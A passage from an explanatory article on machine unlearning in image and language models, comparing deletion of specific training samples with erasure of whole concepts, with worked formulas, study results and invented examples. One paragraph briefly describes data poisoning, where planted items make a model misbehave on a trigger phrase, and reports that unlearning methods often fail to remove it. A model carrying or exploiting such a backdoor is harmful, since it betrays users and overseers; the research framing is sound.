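# Choosing What a Generative Model Should Unlearn: Specific Training Samples or Whole Concepts

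## What does it mean for a generative model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects, or no longer produces, something it learned. Many unlearning requests concern generative models, which produce new images or text. A photographer may want an image model to unlearn one picture, which is a sample-level target because it is a specific item in the training data. A film studio may want the same model to stop drawing its cartoon character. That is a concept-level target, meaning a category of content. Other concept-level targets include a painter's style, a living person or a field of knowledge.

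Training turns data into parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how a model responds. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can cleanly locate a given training example among those numbers and remove it. Removing a sample or a concept is therefore unlike deleting a row from a database, and what deletion could mean instead depends on how training works.

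### How the models learn

Most of today's high-quality image generators are diffusion models. During training, the program takes a captioned picture and adds random noise, ranging from a little to enough to hide the picture completely. The network predicts the noise from the noisy picture and the caption, and the program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training on many captioned pictures, the network can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing part of the noise it predicts at each of several dozen steps. The user's text prompt replaces the caption and guides every step, so the same initial noise can become a lighthouse under one prompt and a horse under another. Some image generators work differently. *ScaleErasure* (2026), for instance, describes a method for erasing concepts from a model that builds an image from coarse scales to fine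 ones.

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each token from those before it, and again each error shifts the parameters. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its training data can therefore appear in its answers to prompts that no one foresaw. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, give the example of a model trained on bank records. It might disclose a customer's income when a user asks about that customer by name, or when the user asks only about the income of "someone you know".

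### Memorising an item and learning a pattern

That leak would be a case of memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training item exactly or nearly so. The same training procedure also produces generalisation, the ability to learn a pattern common to many items and apply it to cases the model never saw. The balance between the two depends heavily on how much data there is.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when diffusion models start to copy their training images. They trained models on sets of between 128 and 32,768 grey, thumbnail-sized celebrity faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than about a third of its distance to the second nearest. Convincing faces appeared after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies appeared later, and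 the delay grew in proportion to the number of images, at around 300 steps per image, so copying would begin after some 600,000 steps for a set of 2,000 faces and six million for a set of 20,000. The models were tiny and took no text prompts, so these figures will not carry over to a commercial generator. The finding that models learn general patterns before they copy individual images is more likely to.

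A model trained on a large dataset can still copy from it. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, reproduced training images that appeared many times in its data.

Language models show a comparable trade-off. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes per billion parameters. The models memorised training data until they reached this capacity. When trained on more data than that, they memorised less and began to generalise.

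*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from earlier work by Feldman to measure how far models memorise a single item. Researchers train many models with the item and many without it, then compare how often each group predicts the item's label. The difference is the item's memorisation score. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a high score, because only a model trained on that photograph will answer "chair". An ordinary cat photograph with the right label scores close to zero, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the data.

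### The retraining reference

The same comparison gives the usual standard for deletion. The training data is divided into a forget set, which holds the items to be forgotten, and a retain set, which holds the data whose effect should stay. A new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is called the retraining reference. It is the model that would have existed if the forget set had never been included. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model instead, and some aim to come close to the reference.

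A model that matches the reference can still succeed on parts of the forget set, because deletion removes only what the model could not have learned from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of simple shapes, where the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, since plenty of other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because there are few other stars in the data.

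### Two requests about lighthouses

Take two requests to the developer of an image model: "delete this photograph of a lighthouse" and "stop drawing lighthouses".

The forget set for the first request contains only the one photograph. Thousands of other lighthouse images stay in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set will draw lighthouses about as well as before. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that if the original model never memorised the photograph, it is already close to the retrained model and needs almost no change. A developer can therefore fully meet the first request without meeting the second at all.

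Removing a concept also doesn't remove the influence of a particular training sample. Suppose the developer retrains the model to draw an empty headland in response to the word "lighthouse". The model also learned something about surf, wet rock and evening light from the photograph, and that influence remains. The whole photograph might even come back under a prompt that describes the scene without the word. Erased concepts do return through such indirect prompts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) gives the example of a model that was supposed to have unlearned horses but drew one for "a jockey at the racetrack". Removing the lighthouse concept would therefore not help a photographer who objected to the use of her picture without consent.

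The two requests coincide only when the forget set contains every lighthouse in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues use this case to define concept-level unlearning. Under their definition, the model should match one retrained without any example of the concept, even though the developer has only a few examples. They acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list the full set. Lighthouses appear in the background of wedding photographs, on stamps and in company logos. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, the researcher Ken Liu (2024) describes the same problem for artists, who can supply samples of their style but cannot gather all their work on the internet, let alone other people's adaptations of it. Alberti and colleagues conclude that there is a concrete standard for deleting particular data but not for erasing a concept. That seems right as a description of practice.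 A standard for concepts exists on paper, but applying it requires someone to first solve the original problem of deciding which pictures count as lighthouses.

### Removal and suppression

The lighthouse requests differ in what they target. What happens to the target is a separate question. Removal takes away the influence of training data on the model, while suppression makes certain outputs less likely. Developers tend to use removal for samples and suppression for concepts, but not always. For example, a filter that blocks near-copies of one photograph suppresses a sample without removing its influence on the model.

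Removing information from the training data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number. Even if a developer deletes every record of it and retrains the model, the model may still produce those digits, because it has learned from other entries what telephone numbers look like. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed copies of the copyrighted Mickey Mouse images, yet it draws a recognisable Mickey. The data did include people's own snapshots of the character, from places such as Disney World, so the example shows how easily a deletion list can miss relevant images more than it shows that a model can draw Mickey without having seen him.

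A system can also suppress a concept without removing it. An output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole keeps its information about Spiderman even if the image model has lost it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether methods that alter the model itself destroy a concept or merely steer the model away from producing it. Given a partly masked picture, or one that the original model had half finished, several edited models completed the supposedly erased concept, so a model that no longer draws lighthouses on request may still be able to finish a picture of one.

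Whether a requester needs removal or suppression depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that data was used without consent, suppression does not address it. When the concern is what users can generate, removal may be unnecessary and will often be insufficient. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases the parties mainly care about output.

### A short history, and a quarrel over the word

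Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015 for systems that could forget chosen data and everything derived from them, although a 2001 method called "decremental learning" had done something similar for one type of classifier. Privacy law motivated the work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, includes a right to erasure. Many researchers took this right to cover trained models as well as stored records, but lawyers still debate that reading. Early methods dealt with classifiers and clustering. One well-known scheme, from 2021, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one of them. In 2023, groups led by Gandikota, Kumari and Zhang introduced concept erasure in text-to-image models, and for some time work on unlearning in diffusion models focused almost entirely on it. The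 literature then grew quickly. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

Researchers disagree about whether one word should cover all this, and the two main proposals assign it in opposite ways. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would keep "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model as the test, and would call the rest suppression, editing or refusal, depending on the case. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that same deletion "untraining". They reason that training fits a finite set of examples while learning reaches beyond it, so unlearning should also reach beyond the forget set. Most papers still use "unlearning" for both, so readers can't tell from the word alone which result a method is meant to achieve.

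### What a target specification has to settle

Yoon and colleagues give a further reason for treating concepts separately. A request to forget Stephen King might cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. No amount of data can settle which of these to include, so someone has to choose. A sample-level target leaves fewer choices, but the developer must still decide whether the forget set should include crops and re-uploaded copies of the lighthouse photograph along with the original.

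A request to "stop drawing lighthouses" involves more choices. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that researchers rarely spell these choices out, which makes results hard to compare. They propose that every request state three things. The query scope is the range of prompts over which the target must stay absent. It could cover only the English word, or also translations, descriptions such as "the tower that warns ships", and half-finished pictures. The presence criterion is the rule, classifier or judge used to decide whether an image contains a lighthouse, including in unclear cases such as a white speck on the horizon. The preservation scope lists what must survive. It matters most for the target's close neighbours, such as windmills, water towers and harbours at dusk, because they are likely to suffer from over-erasure, the loss of content outside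 the intended target.

An image model will still draw something when a user types the name of an erased concept, so many erasure methods also require developers to choose an anchor concept, which the model learns to produce instead. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) replaces "The Batman" with "a character". For the lighthouse, the anchor could be a plain tower or a bare headland, which would give rather different pictures to a user who asked for a lighthouse.

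## What does deleting specific training samples achieve?

A sample-level request has a clear measure of success, because the developer can compare the result with a model retrained without the deleted samples. However, training the same model twice does not give the same parameters, because each run starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. Retraining can therefore produce a range of models, some more probable than others, and so can an unlearning procedure. Formal definitions of unlearning compare these two distributions.

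### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means that the two distributions are identical. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition. Training in shards also achieves it, but only if the developer trained the model that way from the start. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply it afterwards to a model such as Llama 3 405B, Meta's large language model. They avoid the term "exact unlearning" because readers may think it means that a method can perfectly unlearn anything, including patterns the model learned from many items at once.

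Approximate unlearning allows a gap. In the general form that Yoon and colleagues give, the researcher chooses a way to measure the distance between the two distributions and a tolerance that the distance must not exceed. A widely used version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a published result reveals about any one person's data. Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure produces and R the model that retraining on the retain set produces. The procedure achieves (ε,δ)-approximate unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

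Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

Pr[U ∈ S] is the probability that the unlearned model belongs to the set S, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, while δ (delta) allows a small extra difference. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

For example, let S be the set of models that reproduce the photographer's lighthouse picture when a user types its caption. Suppose 2% of retrained models do so, because similar pictures remain in the data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the first inequality requires the unlearned model's probability of being in S to be at most 2.3%, and the second requires it to be at least 1.7%. A procedure that pushed the probability below 1.7% would therefore also fail the test, even though it avoided the photograph more thoroughly than retraining.

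Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, object that closeness to a retrained model guarantees little about behaviour. They give the example of a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. If a is 1,000 and the input is 1, changing b by only 0.01 moves the output by 10. The objection is fair against methods that only bring the parameters close to those of a retrained model, but it doesn't apply to the two inequalities, which hold for every set of models, including sets defined by what the models produce. In practice, though, proofs of this kind exist mainly for linear models and other simple cases, and hardly any exist for generative models.

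Alkhatib and colleagues raise a problem with proving exact unlearning, citing earlier work in which a developer could forge a training log. The log lists the data batches and parameter changes at each step and appears to leave out the forget set, yet it arrives at the same parameters as training that included it. An outsider with the finished model and the log can't tell whether the developer used the forget set. Exact unlearning describes how a developer made a model, so nobody can confirm it from the parameters alone.

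### Deleting a face from a diffusion model

When retraining is too expensive and there is no usable proof of deletion, researchers adjust the existing model and test its outputs. For diffusion models, Alberti and colleagues developed SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores), which combines two simpler methods.

Naive deletion continues ordinary training on the retain set alone. It doesn't train against the forget set, so the developer has to hope that the model gradually forgets those images. Gradient ascent trains on the forget set, adjusting the parameters to increase the prediction error. This quickly removes the images, but the error has no upper limit, so the predicted noise keeps growing and the model eventually forgets everything else as well.

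The two methods have a simple mathematical connection. Suppose that the training set X contains n images and the forget set A contains k of them. Write L(X) for the model's average error over the training set, L(A) for its average error over the forget set and L(retain) for its average error over the rest. Then

L(retain) = n/(n−k) · L(X) − k/(n−k) · L(A),

because the total error over the retained images is the total over all images minus the total over the forgotten ones. Reducing L(retain) therefore already involves a little gradient ascent on the forget set. For one face among 30,000, its weight is 1/29,999. SISS makes that part stronger by minimising

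n/(n−k) · L(X) − (1 + s) · k/(n−k) · L(A),

where s is a positive number. Alberti and colleagues adjust s during training so that the second term pulls on the parameters about a tenth as strongly as the first. This keeps the error on the forget set from running away.

The importance sampling in SISS saves computing time. Calculating both terms directly would take two passes through the network, one for a noisy training image and one for a noisy image from the forget set. SISS uses a single noisy image, which comes from the forget set with probability λ (lambda), and weights the two terms to correct for the choice. In theory, λ should make no difference on average. In the experiments, λ = 0 behaved like naive deletion and λ = 1 like gradient ascent. Alberti and colleagues, who settled on λ = 0.5, tentatively attribute this difference to random variation between training steps.

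They tested the method on a model that takes no text prompts and was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity faces. They chose six faces at random and unlearned each one separately in 60 training steps. To check whether the model could still reproduce a face, they partly covered the original photograph with noise, had the model remove the noise, and ran the result through an automatic copy detector, which gives higher scores to closer copies of the original. They measured general image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They also tested EraseDiff, an earlier method that trains the model to predict unrelated random noise for the forgotten images.

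| Method | Similarity to the deleted face | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| Naive deletion | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| SISS (λ = 0.5) | 0.36 | 25.1 |
| SISS without importance sampling | 0.32 | 20.1 |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 117.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 334.3 |

Naive deletion had no effect on the face after 60 steps. Gradient ascent reached the lowest similarity, but it did so by ruining the model's output in general. SISS cut the similarity by more than half and preserved the quality of the other faces. It also worked when Alberti and colleagues removed 50 faces one after another.

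These results show that the model stopped restoring the face, but they don't show that it matches the retraining reference, because the comparison includes no retrained face model. Alberti and colleagues did include a retrained model in a smaller experiment, where they added a picture of a T-shirt to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that it made up 1% of the training data. The T-shirt appeared in 0.74% of the original model's samples and in none of the samples from the retrained model or the SISS model. SISS took 300 steps, while retraining took 117,500. Alberti and colleagues also calculated how improbable the T-shirt was under each model, with higher scores meaning less probable. The original model scored 1.00, the retrained model 6.17 and the SISS model 8.09. They count the SISS model's higher score as an improvement on retraining, but by the standard of the retraining reference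 it went too far, because the T-shirt became less probable than it would be for a model trained without it.

The same thing happens with faces, and the effect is larger. Park and Park (2026), in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, repeated the experiment and added two tests for detecting whether an image was in the training data. In the original model, the errors for images outside the training set were 1.1 to 1.3 times those for training images. After SISS, the errors for the deleted faces were 108 times as large on one test and 278 times on the other. A deleted face therefore stands out from faces that the developer never used, and someone with access to the model might be able to work out that the person pictured had asked for deletion.

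Park and Park also question the similarity score, because a blurry picture scores low even if the model has forgotten nothing specific. Their corrected score scales every change to the same size before measuring it. Gradient ascent then scores 0.55, close to naive deletion's 0.61, while SISS scores 0.43. An automatic attractiveness rating for the restored pictures falls from 6.1 after naive deletion to 4.1 after SISS, so the damage is concentrated around the deleted face, where FID doesn't detect it. As a remedy, they apply the forgetting only at intermediate noise levels, where the particular face is determined, and only to coarse features. This lowers the corrected similarity to 0.35 and raises the rating to 5.5. Even so, the errors for deleted faces remain about 6 and 53 times those for training images.

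Stable Diffusion, which takes text prompts, required several workarounds. Alberti and colleagues collected 45 prompts that made version 1.4 copy a training image. Each prompt had only one matching image in the training data, but SISS needs images to keep as well as images to forget. They therefore generated 128 pictures from each prompt and sorted them into copies, which became the forget set, and other pictures, which became the retain set. Many prompts produced only copies, so they edited those prompts by hand until some pictures were not copies, in one case by adding two stray apostrophes to "Mothers influence on her young hippo". They counted a prompt as a success if none of 16 pictures generated after unlearning was a copy and the image quality remained good.

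SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the prompts, and the effect carried over to the unedited versions of those prompts better than with the other methods. This is useful but closer to suppression than removal, because the forget set consisted of the model's own copies and the test covered prompts the researchers already knew about. Alberti and colleagues leave for future work whether a different prompt would bring the image back. They also caution that the method may not satisfy copyright law, because it has to use the copyrighted image to delete it.

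### What the list leaves out

All these methods act only on the items in the forget set. The photographer who wants her lighthouse picture removed will probably supply one file. The training data may also contain a cropped version from a travel blog, a scan of a calendar that printed it and a painting based on it. If these stay in the retain set, even a perfectly retrained model will learn from them much of what it would have learned from the photograph.

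Finding the copies is hard because training datasets rarely record where an item came from or whom it concerns. Bogen and colleagues note that deletion laws often refer to well-defined data, such as the contents of a user's account, but web-scraped datasets have no equivalent. A developer has to search with other machine-learning tools, which make mistakes, and decide which photographs count as a person's data.

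*Opt-In Art* (2024) suggests how many items a careful search can miss. The project aimed to train an image model on photographs, with no art. It started from a dataset that was supposed to contain only photographs, removed pictures whose captions mentioned art, and then removed those that an image-recognition model scored as similar to art-related terms. Before filtering, 315 of 10,000 images contained artwork, such as a tapestry or a sculpture in the background, and afterwards 72 still did. At that rate, a dataset of ten million pictures would still include about 72,000 that contain artwork.

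Searching captions for a name is no more reliable. For *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues searched the LAION dataset used to train Stable Diffusion for the actor Thandiwe Newton and found 172 pictures. Many captions spell her first name "Thandie", and a search for that spelling found another 12,177. A forget set built from the first search would have covered about 1.4% of the pictures found by the two searches. Caption searches also return the wrong images. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions named a person or artist showed that person or that artist's work. About a quarter of the images that Verma and colleagues tried to retrieve had disappeared from the web, so a developer who kept only the links could no longer check them.

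Influence can also reach a model through data that another model produced. To build the image model CommonCanvas, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (*CommonCanvas*, 2024) collected about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, mostly without usable captions, and used a captioning model called BLIP-2 to describe them. BLIP-2 had been trained on 400 million image and text pairs from LAION. Someone whose picture was in LAION could therefore have slightly influenced CommonCanvas even if none of their pictures were in its training set. Gokaslan and colleagues argue that very little influence is passed on this way, because a short caption leaves out almost everything in an image. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and the dog that CommonCanvas generated from those words looked nothing like him. The argument is convincing for the appearance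 of a particular image, but less convincing when a model learns from another model's long and detailed answers.

In text, the leftover copies include paraphrases. A passage from a newspaper article may survive in a forum quotation, an encyclopedia summary and another newspaper's report of the same events. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give the information if it remains in data the developer is allowed to use. This will look like failure to the person who made the request, even though the developer deleted exactly what was on the list.

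### Does deletion prevent the output?

Even deleting a complete list of samples may not keep the information in them out of a model's outputs. A model that can still produce a deleted telephone number reveals little unless it connects the number with its owner. Bogen and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a developer removes all of one person's records and retrains, but the data still includes people of similar age, background and address. When a user gives the model some public facts about the person, it correctly infers a health condition from those facts and the other people's data. A user can also paste a deleted document into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if the developer had never removed it.

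CommonCanvas is a natural experiment for images because it resembles a model retrained after every unlicensed picture was deleted. The model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, but Gokaslan and colleagues show a small version failing to draw Elsa from *Frozen* or the characters of *The Lion King*. Stable Diffusion 2 draws a recognisable Elsa and something close to the lions. The captions may explain part of the difference, since a model can only learn to connect a name with a face if the captions include the name, and BLIP-2's captions left out Snoopy's. The number of remaining pictures probably matters too.

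Verma and colleagues tried to measure how much that number matters. They define the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images that lets a model produce recognisable pictures of a concept. The direct way to find it would be to train one model with ten pictures of an artist's work, another with a hundred and so on, which they estimate could cost about $10 million for a single artist. Instead, they used existing models and compared artists and other people who appear in the training data different numbers of times.

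They assembled four groups of 400 concepts: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. To estimate how many training images showed each concept, they searched the captions in LAION for its name, then used a face or style recogniser to discard pictures that didn't show the person or style. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each concept with Stable Diffusion, using five prompts, and used the recogniser to score how closely these resembled the training pictures. Finally, they ordered the concepts in each group from rarest to most common and used a statistical method for detecting sudden changes to find where the average score jumped.

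| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise the thresholds as 200 to 600 images, although the estimates for classical styles are lower. Human ratings largely agreed with these thresholds. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings fell on the expected side of the threshold in 82.5% of cases. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles did so in 95% of cases.

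The method depends on three assumptions. Concepts within a group must be interchangeable, so that an artist with 300 pictures shows how well the model would imitate another artist if he also had 300. Nothing else can influence both the number of pictures and the quality of the imitation. Every picture must also contribute equally, which is not quite true. Stable Diffusion draws a poor likeness of Cacee Cobb even though the researchers counted 706 pictures of her, and she appears alone in only six of them. Politicians appear alone about twice as often as celebrities do, which may be why their threshold is lower. The thresholds are rough averages for these models and this dataset, so a developer cannot assume that 364 pictures is a safe limit for any particular person.

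Deleting training samples seems most likely to control a model's output for people and artists who are not well known. LAION contains about 213,000 pictures of Van Gogh's work. Deleting one would not affect the model's ability to imitate him, and deleting 99.9% would still leave about 213, which is above both estimated style thresholds for Stable Diffusion 1.1. But for a painter with 150 pictures online, removing most of them and retraining could be enough to stop recognisable imitation. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. Verma and colleagues compared different concepts in finished models without deleting anything, and a model that has already learned a style may keep it through fine-tuning, even if a retrained model would never have learned it.

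### Abilities that came from the deleted data

Deletion achieves less than people expect, and it can also require more. Yoon and colleagues call an ability a "derived capability" if a model gained it from the forget set and can apply it well beyond that set.

In their main example, a company takes step-by-step mathematics solutions from a rival's language model without permission and trains its own model on them. The model becomes better at mathematics, and the rival demands that the company make it unlearn the solutions. If an evaluator only checks whether the model still answers the original questions, the company can pass by training it to refuse them, even though the model would keep the skill it gained from the solutions.

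The retraining reference gives a stricter test. Say the model solves 75% of a fresh set of problems, while a model trained without the rival's solutions solves 60%. Successful deletion should lower the score to about 60%, but no further, because the model learned the rest of the skill legitimately from the company's other data. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncomfortable, since the developer has to make a useful model worse. Using a method designed to preserve the extra 15 points might be a good product decision, but it would not remove the solutions' influence.

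A model probably gains too little general ability from a single photograph among millions for the effect to be detectable, so derived capabilities matter mostly for large forget sets. Data poisoning is an exception. An attacker adds a few specially made items to the training data so that, for example, the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. The unwanted influence of these items is entirely a derived behaviour, and none of it is worth keeping. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour, even though the forget set contained exactly the poisoned items. This is strong evidence that adjusting a model until it stops reproducing certain items is not equivalent to retraining without them.

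They recommend testing for such abilities with new tasks that don't overlap with the forget set. They also suggest giving the unlearned model a little harmless extra training. If a supposedly deleted ability comes back quickly, and the same training doesn't produce it in the reference model, the influence was still there. When full retraining costs too much, a developer can use the best available substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before the disputed data was added, and explain how it falls short.

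### Should only deletion count as unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting data, as opposed to controlling output, because the name implies a guarantee, and they think researchers are claiming that guarantee on the wrong evidence. Many papers on language models score forgetting with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text, and treat lower scores as better. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero, while a model retrained without the data might score higher because it can still give partly correct answers from other sources. The refusing model can therefore rank as better at forgetting even though it behaves less like a retrained model. TOFU, a test for language models, guards against this by including a retrained model for comparison, but that safeguard is lost when later researchers leave the retrained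 model out.

Feng and colleagues define unlearning in generative models more broadly, as making target-related outputs less likely while preserving other behaviour at a reasonable cost. They give three reasons. Retraining a modern generative model costs so much that developers can rarely produce a retrained model for comparison. Similarity to a retrained model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the target out of the outputs. Information about the target can also survive in paraphrases, associations and related images after the memorised items are gone.

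Bogen and colleagues also include both removal and suppression in their definition, but mainly to describe how researchers already use the term. Researchers' aims expanded from the training data to the outputs because generative models can produce almost anything, unlike classifiers, which choose from a short, fixed list of answers. Bogen and colleagues have reservations about this expansion. They remark that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and looks more like alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Their position is closer to that of Yoon and colleagues than it appears from the wording.

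Feng and colleagues are right that deletion often fails to control outputs, and Yoon and colleagues accept this. Yoon and colleagues argue that retraining can be the correct standard even though it is expensive, and that a developer who can't meet it should claim something else. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that the first always involves a comparison with a retrained model or a stated substitute. This seems the most workable solution, because the wider usage is too common to reverse and readers can tell from the qualifier which kind of evidence to look for.

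Besides disagreeing about the name, Alkhatib and colleagues would replace the retraining reference with a statistical limit on how often a model produces unwanted output. They prefer a model that used someone's data but comes with a guarantee that it will not reveal private facts about them to a model that never used the data but may still reveal such facts. That would suit a person who fears exposure, but not the photographer who never agreed to the use of her picture. The limit would also hold only for prompts similar to those on which the developer measured it, and the developer would first have to decide which outputs count as unwanted.

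## How is a concept specified as a target in an image model?

Retraining a model without one photograph gives a standard for judging whether that photograph has been deleted. It gives no such standard for erasing a concept, because the model may have learned the concept from what *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls a "large and unknown subset" of its training data.

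A concept has no retrained model to serve as a reference until someone decides which images belong to it. The choice is unclear even for a unique object such as the Eiffel Tower. A developer could remove every photograph whose caption names the tower, but that would leave views of Paris with the tower in the distance, film posters, children's drawings, and pictures of the half-size replica in Las Vegas and the similar-looking Tokyo Tower. Each choice of which of these to remove gives a different forget set and therefore a different retrained model, so developers usually skip retraining and define success by what the model produces.

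Unlearning studies also need a standard for what should stay the same, and most use the original model's pictures. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, argue that this choice lacks justification. In their tests, the original Stable Diffusion drew Tokyo Tower in the wrong shape, so a method would score worse for changing an incorrect picture. They would rather compare with a retrained model, but retraining is expensive, and the training data for Stable Diffusion's text encoder (the part that turns a prompt into numbers) is not public.

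### The specification as a formula

Feng and colleagues express the query scope, presence criterion and preservation scope mathematically. The query scope starts with ordinary prompts for the target, such as "a photo of the Eiffel Tower". The developer adds a list of changes that should not bring the target back, such as translating the prompt, paraphrasing it or asking for a drawing. The presence criterion is a function h(x, y) that scores a picture y, given a prompt x, from 0 (target absent) to 1 (target present). Feng and colleagues recommend a graded score for concepts because their boundaries are unclear.

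Let P be the original model and Q the model after unlearning. The target risk is the average score over ordinary prompts for the target:

R(Q) = E[h(x, y)],

where E means the average, x is one of those prompts and y is a picture that Q generates from it. The robust target risk, R_rob(Q), is the highest average that any of the listed changes produces. If a model passes in English but draws the tower for every prompt in French, its robust risk is high.

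The preservation scope gives two further quantities, both average distances between the outputs of P and Q. D(Q) is the average over a broad range of prompts unrelated to the target. Boundary distortion, B(Q), is the average over prompts close to the target, such as "Tokyo Tower" or "an electricity pylon". B(Q) needs a separate measurement because damage to a few neighbours would barely change an average over thousands of prompts. The developer chooses how to measure distance, for example by comparing image features or classifier accuracy.

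The whole request is then to minimise

D(Q) + λB(Q) + μC(Q), subject to R_rob(Q) ≤ ε.

C(Q) measures the resources that unlearning uses, such as computing time and data. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the neighbours matter compared with everything else, and μ (mu) does the same for C(Q). The tolerance ε is the highest robust risk that the developer will accept. It is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

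Suppose, with invented figures, that two edited models both meet the tolerance and cost the same. Model 1 hardly changes unrelated pictures (D = 0.02) but damages other towers (B = 0.30), while Model 2 has D = 0.06 and B = 0.10. The better model has the lower D + λB. With λ = 0.1, that is Model 1, at 0.05 against 0.07, but with λ = 1 it is Model 2, at 0.16 against 0.32. The choice changes at λ = 0.2, and whether to set λ above or below that is a value judgement.

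The form of the problem also contains a value judgement, because it puts suppression before preservation. Every acceptable model must meet the suppression condition, and preservation is only maximised among the models that do. A developer who sets ε close to zero therefore accepts in advance whatever damage those models do. The formula could instead limit the damage and minimise the risk, which would suit a developer who would rather have the model occasionally generate the Eiffel Tower than lose the ability to generate Tokyo Tower.

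### The Eiffel Tower with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has edited a model to remove the Eiffel Tower and generates 100 pictures from each of four prompts. A classifier scores each picture for the presence of the tower, giving 0.95 to a clear photograph of it, 0.80 to the Las Vegas replica, 0.60 to a drawing, 0.40 to a small tower on a skyline, 0.30 to a different lattice tower and 0 to everything else.

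The developer sets a threshold and counts a picture as showing the Eiffel Tower if its score is at least that high. The table gives the share of pictures counted at each of five thresholds.

| Prompt | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of the Eiffel Tower" | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 32% |
| "the Las Vegas Strip" | 0% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "a child's drawing of Paris" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
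| "the Paris skyline at dusk" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Highest of the four | 2% | 12% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the model passes at a threshold of 0.9 and fails at all the others, although the pictures are the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 includes the replica, 0.5 adds drawings, and 0.35 adds skylines. The choice of threshold therefore determines what counts as an Eiffel Tower.

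The query scope matters as much. If it covers only the first prompt, the model passes at every threshold except 0.25, where it fails because 30 of its pictures show some other tower, which may be what the developer wanted it to draw instead. Using the raw scores without a threshold has the same problem. The target risk for the first prompt is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30, or about 11%, and most of that comes from the pictures of other towers.

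Whether replicas, skylines and drawings should count depends on the reason for the request. A studio that wants no real landmarks in its fantasy game would probably count drawings but might not care about a landmark barely visible in a skyline. A single threshold can't fit every such preference. This classifier scores drawings above skylines, so a developer who wanted to forbid skylines but allow drawings would need a different classifier or a separate criterion for each kind of picture.

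### Erasing whatever the name adds

Developers rarely write out a specification like this before they start. They choose a training method, which determines much of the specification. For example, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced, needs only the concept's name and no images.

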